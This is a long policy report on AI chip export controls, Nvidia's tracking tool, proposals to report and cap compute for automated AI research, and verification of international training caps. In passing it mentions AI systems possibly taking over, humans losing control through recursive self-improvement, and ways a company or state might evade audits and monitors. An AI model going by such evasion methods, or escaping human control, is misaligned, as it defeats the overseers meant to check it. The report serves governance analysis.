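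The department took another 17 months to put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that the department's agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

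The case became a political crisis in late October 2026. The Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang (no relation). Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November after President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. China calls the spying claim groundless. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* notes that no court has made such a finding and that prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

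On the day of his return, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. They were its first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Location checks might have shown earlier whether Megaspeed's chips had left their approved sites. Huang said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its chips. But NextShark reports that Megaspeed rented much of its hardware to the Chinese company Alibaba. If those chips stayed in Southeast Asia, they would have passed every location check while Alibaba used them.

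Better tracking probably would not have shortened the 17 months much either. The department was already investigating and knew enough to ask for the sales records. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his own department had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the list.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies had good reason to think they could legally rent time on chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that American rules stopped them from buying the most advanced chips but did not expressly prohibit renting abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

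On 16 November 2026, four days after Huang resigned, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will give access above a set limit to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", in a single data centre or across several linked ones. A data centre that starts providing such access later also needs permission.

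Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This fits the figure of about 750 chips that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. Running at 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. They could work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The limit therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented computing power for small models but not for frontier training.

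The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if someone files monthly reports on the chips, where they go and who uses them.

Enforcement depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. The same would have been true of the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers. Exporters are expected to keep records of a data centre's customer checks, and must treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign. A Chinese company might hide behind an intermediary, and location checks wouldn't reveal this.

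The rule is also open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill to get that authority. It now argues that its existing ban has covered such services since 2023. Congress could remove most of the doubt by passing a law that covers remote access.

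### Nvidia's objections and its own tracking tool

Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, arguing that its requirements were untested and might not be feasible.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but he concedes that they never put this in writing. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied his account, and Foster has an interest in making Nvidia's objection look insincere.

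Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers install software that collects data about their chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, and the tool can use network delays to estimate where the chips are. The tool was voluntary at first, so, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, a smuggler could decline to install it.

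In early November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the tool if they wanted to become official partners. On 30 November, three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that some specialised AI cloud companies elsewhere outside the United States would also have to use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery.

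Nvidia's decision undermines the claim that tracking is infeasible, though its tool does less than a strict law might require. The tool runs on the H100's generation of chips and the next two, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that only the two newer generations have its cryptographic check of a chip's identity and configuration. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not announced a penalty for refusing to use the tool.

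Some opponents also object that location checks would weaken the chips' security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that the resulting flaws could compromise the systems that use the chips, including those of American allies. Any extra code can contain mistakes, so this is a reason to test the mechanism and keep it simple. The objection is stronger against a remote off-switch, which an attacker could use to shut down a data centre, but neither the Chip Security Act's location requirement nor Nvidia's tool includes one.

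### The defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for half a century, so sponsors often try to attach other measures to it. By 11 November 2026, the Senate's version contained three bills on chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026):

- The Chip Security Act would require checks on the location of exported chips.
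- The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and give Congress more oversight of them.
- The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries and Republican Speaker Mike Johnson supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. The administration gave technical advice but did not endorse the measures.

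Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee and the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the negotiators made few changes. The final Chip Security Act was set to require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring", which is looser than the location verification in the 2025 text. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months, and would restrict remote access.

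At that point Congress had not released or passed the text of the defence bill, and Trump still had to sign it. He has repeatedly said that China should not be able to buy Blackwell chips, which makes a veto over that provision less likely. The location requirement is now very likely to become law.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The technology improved, but not enough to explain the bill's progress. The delay method already worked on H100s in 2025, and the bill's sponsors said then that the necessary technology existed. Fleet Intelligence made large-scale tracking easier. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded that signals were also the cheapest of the three ways to comply. These developments weakened the industry's objection, but the House committee had approved the bill unanimously before most of them.

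Political opposition got another bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the 2025 defence bill even though it required no new technology. The act would have given American companies the first chance to buy AI chips before they went to China. Nvidia led the effort against it with the White House's support, and Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, said the company spent $5 million on lobbying. The Chip Security Act would probably have faced similar opposition that year even if location technology had been perfect.

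Nvidia had much less influence by December 2026. The Democrats had won both houses, the Megaspeed case had embarrassed the company and the administration, and senators from both parties were questioning Huang in public. It is hard to say how much the scandal mattered by itself, because negotiations on the chip provisions had gone on for months. Either way, the decisive obstacle to the bill was political, and the last committee chairman removed most of that obstacle when he gave his approval.

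It is less certain that the law would stop smuggling. If the Commerce Department accepts sworn statements in place of signals, a dishonest company could appear to comply by lying. If the department requires signals, it will need staff to investigate the chips that don't reply and a commerce secretary willing to blacklist important customers of American companies.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could connect. The scandal may help him find votes for it, but a secure version depends on chips that nobody has built yet and that foreign buyers may not accept.

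## Reporting how much compute goes to automated AI research

A location check can show that a chip is in an approved data centre, but not what it is computing. Several American proposals from late 2026 would have each AI company report how it divides all the compute it uses between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers.

### Why attention moved away from the training run

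A threshold on training compute does not count the compute used to run finished models, and the EU's threshold also excludes failed experiments. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that rapid growth in the compute used to run models could undermine such thresholds.

The larger reason is that companies now use AI models to do AI research, which lets them speed up that research without starting a larger training run. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. By November, the evaluator METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

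That summer, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace", or deliberately slow, frontier development. Anthropic's chief executive took up the word in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies should improve their models slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed a conditional version. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. It would encourage a company to move compute and staff to other work only if the company crossed a threshold.

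### Capability research, safety research and serving customers

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group, published the most detailed plan for measuring how much compute goes to automated AI research, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on 17 November 2026. They propose that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then move compute out of capability research.

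The paper defines capability research as any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes training better models, running experiments to improve algorithms, producing and filtering data, and running AI agents that help with any of these. Safety research counts as "non-capabilities R&D" only if it has a minimal effect on capabilities. Serving customers means running models for outside users. The remaining compute is idle or runs classifiers that detect misuse.

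The table gives their illustration of a company before and after it moves compute.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capability total, which falls from 66% to 20%. The 1% is the 20% total minus the 19% for research.

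A cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research doesn't limit the total amount. If the company's total compute grew 3.3-fold, 20% of the new total would equal 66% of the old one, and capability research would have as much compute as it did before the cap. A company that doubled its compute every year would reach that point in about 21 months. The cap would still keep capability research well below what the company could otherwise have done.

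In the version on their group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would mean a one-year delay before an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid burst of progress driven by AI research. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

### From a log of workloads to published shares

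The method starts with a database that lists everything a company runs on its chips and how many GPU-hours each job uses. One GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so a job that keeps 500 chips busy for a day uses 12,000 GPU-hours.

Each entry has details that help an auditor work out what the job was for. For a research job, the company records who owns it, when it ran, what type of chip it ran on, and what code and datasets it used. The company also records which AI agent, if any, started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job itself started. An auditor could use these records to trace an experiment back to the agent that launched it, and so estimate how much research AI systems are doing themselves.

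Entries for customer use record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether any of it will be used for training. They include transcripts unless the company has agreed not to keep them. When employees use a model internally, the entry also lists any AI research jobs that the model launched.

The company then has to add up hours on different chips. An hour on a new chip can do several times as much work as an hour on an old one, so Dean and Larsen would convert everything into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an Nvidia H100. Suppose a company spends 400,000 H100-hours serving customers and 100,000 hours on newer chips doing capability research. Capability research takes 20% of the raw hours. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, its share is:

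250,000 ÷ (400,000 + 250,000) ≈ 38%

With a conversion ratio of 2, the share would be 33%. The ratio therefore affects the share a good deal when a company uses different chips for different work, and Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use.

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. The company also estimates idle compute, such as spare chips and new racks that it hasn't switched on. Counting idle chips helps an auditor check that the log is complete. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million GPU-hours available in two weeks. If its log, including idle time, adds up to 32 million, nearly 5% of its compute is missing from the log, which is almost a quarter of what a 20% cap would allow.

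Finally, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 non-capability projects, chosen so that projects using more compute are more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in that category really belonged under capability research, the probability of the sample including at least one such project would be:

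1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

In the illustration, a tenth of non-capability research is about one percentage point of the company's compute. The sample could therefore reveal fairly small errors, if the descriptions are accurate enough for a reader to recognise a misplaced project.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put these reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in a channel with heavier penalties, such as financial disclosures. Anthropic already has to make such disclosures to investors because its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November.

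### What an error of 6% would mean for a cap

Dean and Larsen don't consider this basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have a strong reason to understate its research. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. Their summary doesn't specify whether this means six percentage points of a company's total compute or 6% of the share being measured, and the method's usefulness for enforcement depends on which is meant.

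If a rule caps capability research at 20% of a company's compute, an auditor can show a violation only with an estimate higher than any that error could produce for a company at exactly 20%.

| Meaning of "6%" | Highest figure for a company at exactly 20% | True share above which an audit always shows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Six percentage points | 26% | 32% |
| 6% of the true share | 21.2% | 22.6% |

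Suppose a company's true share is 25%, so it does a quarter more capability research than the cap allows. Under the first meaning, the auditor could report anything from 19% to 31%, and the company might appear to comply. Under the second, the reported figure would fall between 23.5% and 26.5%, and any value in that range would prove a breach.

To allow for the error and be sure that the true share was at most 20%, a regulator would have to accept only reports of 14% or less on the first meaning, or 18.8% or less on the second. On the first meaning, companies would reasonably object to losing six points of their allowance to measurement error.

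Even the larger error is small compared with the change in the illustration. An auditor would measure the company at 60% to 72% before the cut and 14% to 26% after it. The method could show that a company had moved most of its compute out of capability research, even if it could not settle a dispute over a few percentage points.

### Proposals in California and Congress

The expert report that California published in November recommends that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio. It also recommends allowing the government to limit the use of AI to design AI. The recommended disclosure would be narrower than Dean and Larsen's because it would leave out capability research that isn't automated, such as a training experiment that an engineer designs and starts by hand. The same log could supply both figures, because it records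 which jobs AI agents started.

Lau and colleagues mention Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, whose disclosure and audit duties might require something similar. Without the bill's text, it is unclear whether companies would have to report the share of compute that goes to automated AI research or only describe how they use AI in research.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a law on frontier developers. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the principles in detail:

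- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test models, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
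- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- An agency would set capability thresholds, and developers could not train or deploy models above them unless safety had improved to match.

Amodei prefers the capability thresholds in the last principle to caps on compute, but he proposes no values for the thresholds. His plan therefore doesn't include a cap like Dean and Larsen's, though it might still need their log. To check a waiting period, an auditor has to know which model employees were using and what research it launched, and the log's entries for internal use record both. Dean and Larsen also propose using their disclosures to check waiting periods.

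A wait slows research more when a company finishes new models more often. If it finishes one every 120 days, a 90-day wait leaves 30 days in which it can use the newest model to help build the next. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would leave 106 days. In both cases, the company can keep using the previous model during the wait.

Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay. He said it had helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Diario TI reports that he presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

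### Blurred categories and trade secrets

Much AI research is hard to classify. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as work classed as non-capability research can't advance capabilities much. Counting mixed work as capability research serves that purpose, but it could discourage safety work. A company close to its cap would have to choose between a safety project with useful side effects and one that simply improved its models, and the second might earn more money.

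In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested temporarily halting improvements to frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models. This simpler rule would leave auditors with fewer kinds of research to tell apart, but it would also stop safety research that needs compute for training.

Companies could also object that an auditor would see their code, datasets and unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) partly answers this objection by proposing that auditors get deep but secure access to confidential information and that the public see much less. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Dean and Larsen's plan would also keep the log from the public and publish only percentages and project descriptions. The percentages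 would reveal something about a company's strategy, but publicly traded companies already report their research spending.

Confidential access may be hard to get. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. An auditor who can't see what a job's code does has to rely on the company's description of it.

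### Rivals abroad

If American companies cut their capability research, Chinese ones might catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would require leading laboratories in several countries to agree.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't follow American work so quickly. Chinese companies learn from American models' outputs and from methods that American companies have already shown to work, so they would have less to learn from if American progress slowed. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would probably shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

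The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. If developers hold similar shares of the total in both countries, American developers that used 20% of their compute for capability research would still devote about three times as much to it as Chinese developers have for all purposes. That lead would shrink if China obtained more chips, so a cap on compute for capability research would depend partly on export controls.

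None of this is a strong objection to reporting alone. A company that publishes its shares of compute can continue the same research, although a foreign rival might learn a little from the figures.

### A rule designed by a company it would cover

Several critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI, who considers the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and expects progress to accelerate dramatically despite them. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would go much further, permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

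Charlie Bullock, who had criticised Anthropic's draft bill in October, agreed with much of the essay but doubted that the company would support a law based on it. He wrote that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted and that it contained little of what Amodei now proposes. Bullock suggested that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly. Amodei has responded to the general worry about self-regulation by saying that self-regulation isn't enough and that he wants binding rules that leave states free to go further.

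Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, object to judging models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so an approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This argument is stronger against Amodei's capability thresholds than against compute reporting, because an auditor can count GPU-hours without knowing how dangerous a model is.

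### Which limit is likely to decide, and what a trial would need to show

No legislature has voted on any of these proposals, so any judgement about the main obstacle to them is a forecast. For a duty to report the share of compute used for automated research, without a cap, the main obstacle is probably political, because companies can log their own workloads and even a rough figure would be informative. The duty would also be a small burden if automated research turned out to be harmless, which is one of the tests Fist, Khan and colleagues set for early rules in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They recommend more transparency about automated research but are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its drawbacks. California looks the most likely place to start, since its own experts recommended the disclosure and its legislators could introduce bills from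 7 December.

Even a legislature with a large majority for a 20% cap could not enforce it precisely if audits might be wrong by six points. The problem is worse between countries, where *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects that checking only totals, such as the fraction of compute used for training, won't be enough. Researchers are working on stronger evidence. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes pilots of systems meant to prove, for example, that a set of chips is only running models, not training them.

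A trial inside one or two companies could settle much of the uncertainty about a domestic rule. Two teams of auditors could independently classify the same two weeks of logs. If one team found 18% capability research and the other 27%, the categories would be too vague to enforce a 20% cap, even if the company was honest. The auditors would also have to check the total compute in the logs against an independent count of the company's chips.

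Measuring the error is harder when somebody is trying to mislead the auditors. With the company's consent, a separate team could mislabel some jobs and see how many the auditors found. If the mislabelled jobs took 5% of the company's compute and the auditors caught four-fifths of that, the remaining error would be one percentage point. The result should be reported with its unit, the number of staff the audit took and the access the auditors needed, so that legislators could judge whether the audit would work at five companies every two weeks. METR might be able to run such a trial, because Anthropic agreed in October to let it assess the company's models and safety practices.

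## A treaty that caps training compute

A domestic limit on AI research doesn't bind developers in other countries, so some researchers have proposed a treaty that would limit the size of training runs everywhere. No government has agreed to one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They fear that such a system would cause human extinction.

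Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would:

- ban training runs above 10^24 operations
- approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24
- ban further training of an existing model if it takes more than 10^23 operations
- keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility
- ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to check.

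People could keep using existing models, including larger ones, and treaty members could exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The halt might last for decades. One possible condition for ending it is a multi-year record of researchers solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

### The proposals and their numbers

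*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four set thresholds, and the other four describe verification methods without specifying thresholds. Three of the four that set thresholds are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

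| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Limit on a cluster's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 operations, or 16 H100s | 10^24 | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None set | 10^25 | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 operations, or 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^27 | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 operations, or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^27 | 10^20 FLOP/s |

Miotti and Aguirre would ban runs of the same size, but their speed limits make the two proposals quite different. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so Miotti's limit allows a cluster of about 10,000 H100s and Aguirre's about 100,000. If the chips run at 40% of their peak, the largest cluster Miotti allows would need this long to reach 10^27 operations:

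10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years

The largest cluster allowed under Aguirre's proposal would need about nine and a half months. Under Miotti's proposal, the largest run a cluster could finish in a year would be about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold in the US state laws, so the speed limit would stop most developers long before the ban did.

Earlier treaty proposals mostly had lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists thresholds of 10^21 FLOP from Miotti and Wasil, 10^23 from Bilge, 10^24 from Trager and others, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. A single H100 could exceed the lowest of these in about a month. Miotti has put his name to thresholds that differ by a factor of a million, which suggests that the choice of threshold depends heavily on the rest of the treaty.

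### Why the bans differ a thousandfold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies the ban at 10^24 operations on grounds of danger. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, and current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or automating AI research. The institute compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It therefore set the limit somewhat below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), two models near the frontier in 2025. A run of 10^24 operations costs around $1 million.

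A higher threshold would be easier for inspectors to monitor, but the institute gave this little weight. It describes its figure as a gamble that 10^24 operations are not enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty starts.

Miotti and Aguirre would each allow much larger training runs, with a ban at 10^27 operations. Both would require licenses for runs between 10^25 and 10^27, so a regulator could still refuse a dangerous run in that range. Their ban is a backstop to a licensing system that covers most frontier training, which explains part of the thousandfold difference. A ban at 10^27 is also easier for companies and governments to accept, since few of their past runs would have broken it. Either author may have chosen the limit for that reason, but the limit alone doesn't prove it.

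The treaty's cap of 10^24 is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in the US state laws. Developers above those thresholds have to test their models or publish reports, whereas the treaty would forbid training above its cap. A government that has just persuaded its companies to accept reporting rules at 10^26 would find it much harder to win their agreement to a ban at 10^24.

### What 16 chips can do

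Scher and colleagues would let people own up to 16 H100s without monitoring, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of it, perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second:

- to reach 10^22: 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) = 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days
- to reach 10^24: 10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

An owner could therefore pass the monitoring threshold in less than three weeks without anybody knowing, but would need years to pass the threshold for the ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a shorter time for the ban, 730 days. That figure is consistent with chips running at half their peak speed and using 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but double that peak. The institute thinks a run this long might be detected, but it concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be reliably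 monitored.

The limit would still greatly slow a state that cheated. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that verification should make a prohibited run more than 100 times slower or costlier, because a state might spend billions of dollars on breaking a treaty. A group of 16 chips is 625 times slower than a cluster of 10,000, but a state could link many small groups over the internet. A hundred groups would cost about $50 million and could reach 10^24 operations in 18 days if the distance between them didn't reduce their speed. In practice they would lose some speed, but even if they lost four-fifths of it, the run would take about three months.

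Better algorithms would also make the limit too generous. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, inspectors would have to watch groups of about five H100s after one year, groups of two after two years and single chips after three. Scher and colleagues say this is why they would ban research as well as large training runs, though they describe such bans as normally a bad idea. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

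### Verification in layers

No single method can show that a country is keeping to a cap, so the proposals combine several that fail in different ways.

The first layer is a register of AI chips. New chips are fairly easy to register because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Existing chips are harder to register. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million could remain unaccounted for.

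Inspectors would then visit the registered data centres, count the chips and check a random sample of their identity codes. Cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone removed chips between visits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar monitoring of exits in START, their 1991 treaty on nuclear weapons.

Monitoring power and network use can partly reveal what a data centre's chips are doing. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data, while a few dozen can run a finished model and send out only text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve customers but could not easily train a large model together. This method works with existing chips, and inspectors would not need to see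 any code. However, it would hinder some permitted uses, such as generating video, and better methods for training over slow connections could defeat it.

Monitoring based on power readings alone is easier to evade. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a developer could disguise training as ordinary use by making it about 20% slower. Inspectors could make the readings more reliable by reviewing the code once, recording how much power the approved work draws, and investigating if the pattern later changes.

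Checks of the workload itself give stronger evidence. The developer keeps a record of a training run, including its data, settings and saved copies of the model at several stages. Inspectors then:

1. choose a short part of the run
2. repeat it from one saved copy, using the recorded data and settings
3. compare the result with the next saved copy.

If the two match, the developer probably used its chips as it said. Inspectors also have to confirm that the model began with random parameters, because otherwise a developer could present one large run as several small ones. They would do this in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak the model, and no such data centre exists.

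Inspectors can then add up the work they have verified and see whether the remaining chip time is enough for a banned run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s performs about 10^25 operations in a month at 40% of peak speed. To rule out a run of 10^24 in that month, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of its work. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99%. Neither site could reach a cap of 10^27 in a month, so inspectors could rule out a violation in that time without checking any of the work.

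Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would look for what the host country has not declared. Agencies can study satellite images, electricity use and equipment purchases. Inspectors could interview researchers in neutral countries, and governments could offer asylum to anyone who reported a secret project. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, which makes it practical to track most of them. Tracking them would also mean governments monitoring people because of their expertise.

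### Hidden clusters

Finding undeclared chips becomes much harder as the cap gets lower. Satellites can usually identify a data centre with 10,000 H100s because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

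The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would take to break the lowest and highest of the four bans, with chips running at 40% of their peak.

| Hidden H100s | How easy they are to find | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, but possible | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Satellites usually find them unless the owner disguises the site | 3 days | 8 years |
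| 1,000 | The site looks like many other buildings | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | No distinctive sign from outside | 9.5 months | 790 years |

A state would need about 79,000 hidden H100s to break the 10^27 FLOP cap within a year, but only 79 to break the 10^24 FLOP cap. Satellites and spies have a good chance of finding the larger cluster and almost no chance of finding the smaller one, so a treaty with the lower cap would depend on tracing nearly every chip before anyone could hide it.

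Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as the cap falls. Their figure of 10,000 H100s rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They assessed only technical feasibility, and they warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop a treaty before the technical limits do.

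### What the feasibility ratings assume

Scher and Thiergart rated dozens of verification mechanisms. "High" means there is no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably complete in a year. "Low" means the mechanism is either a very difficult technical project or particularly unacceptable politically.

All the ratings assume that governments worldwide are as determined to act as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the ratings, which they describe as quick, preliminary estimates. The table gives some of the ratings. Its last column, based on how each mechanism works, lists the people who would have to cooperate.

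| Mechanism | Rating | Time to design and implement | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year | Nobody in the country being watched |
| Register of chips and owners | High | Under 1 year | Chip owners and their governments |
| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year | The host government |
| Interviews with researchers | High | Under 1 year | The researchers and their government |
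| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years | Data centre owners and the host government |
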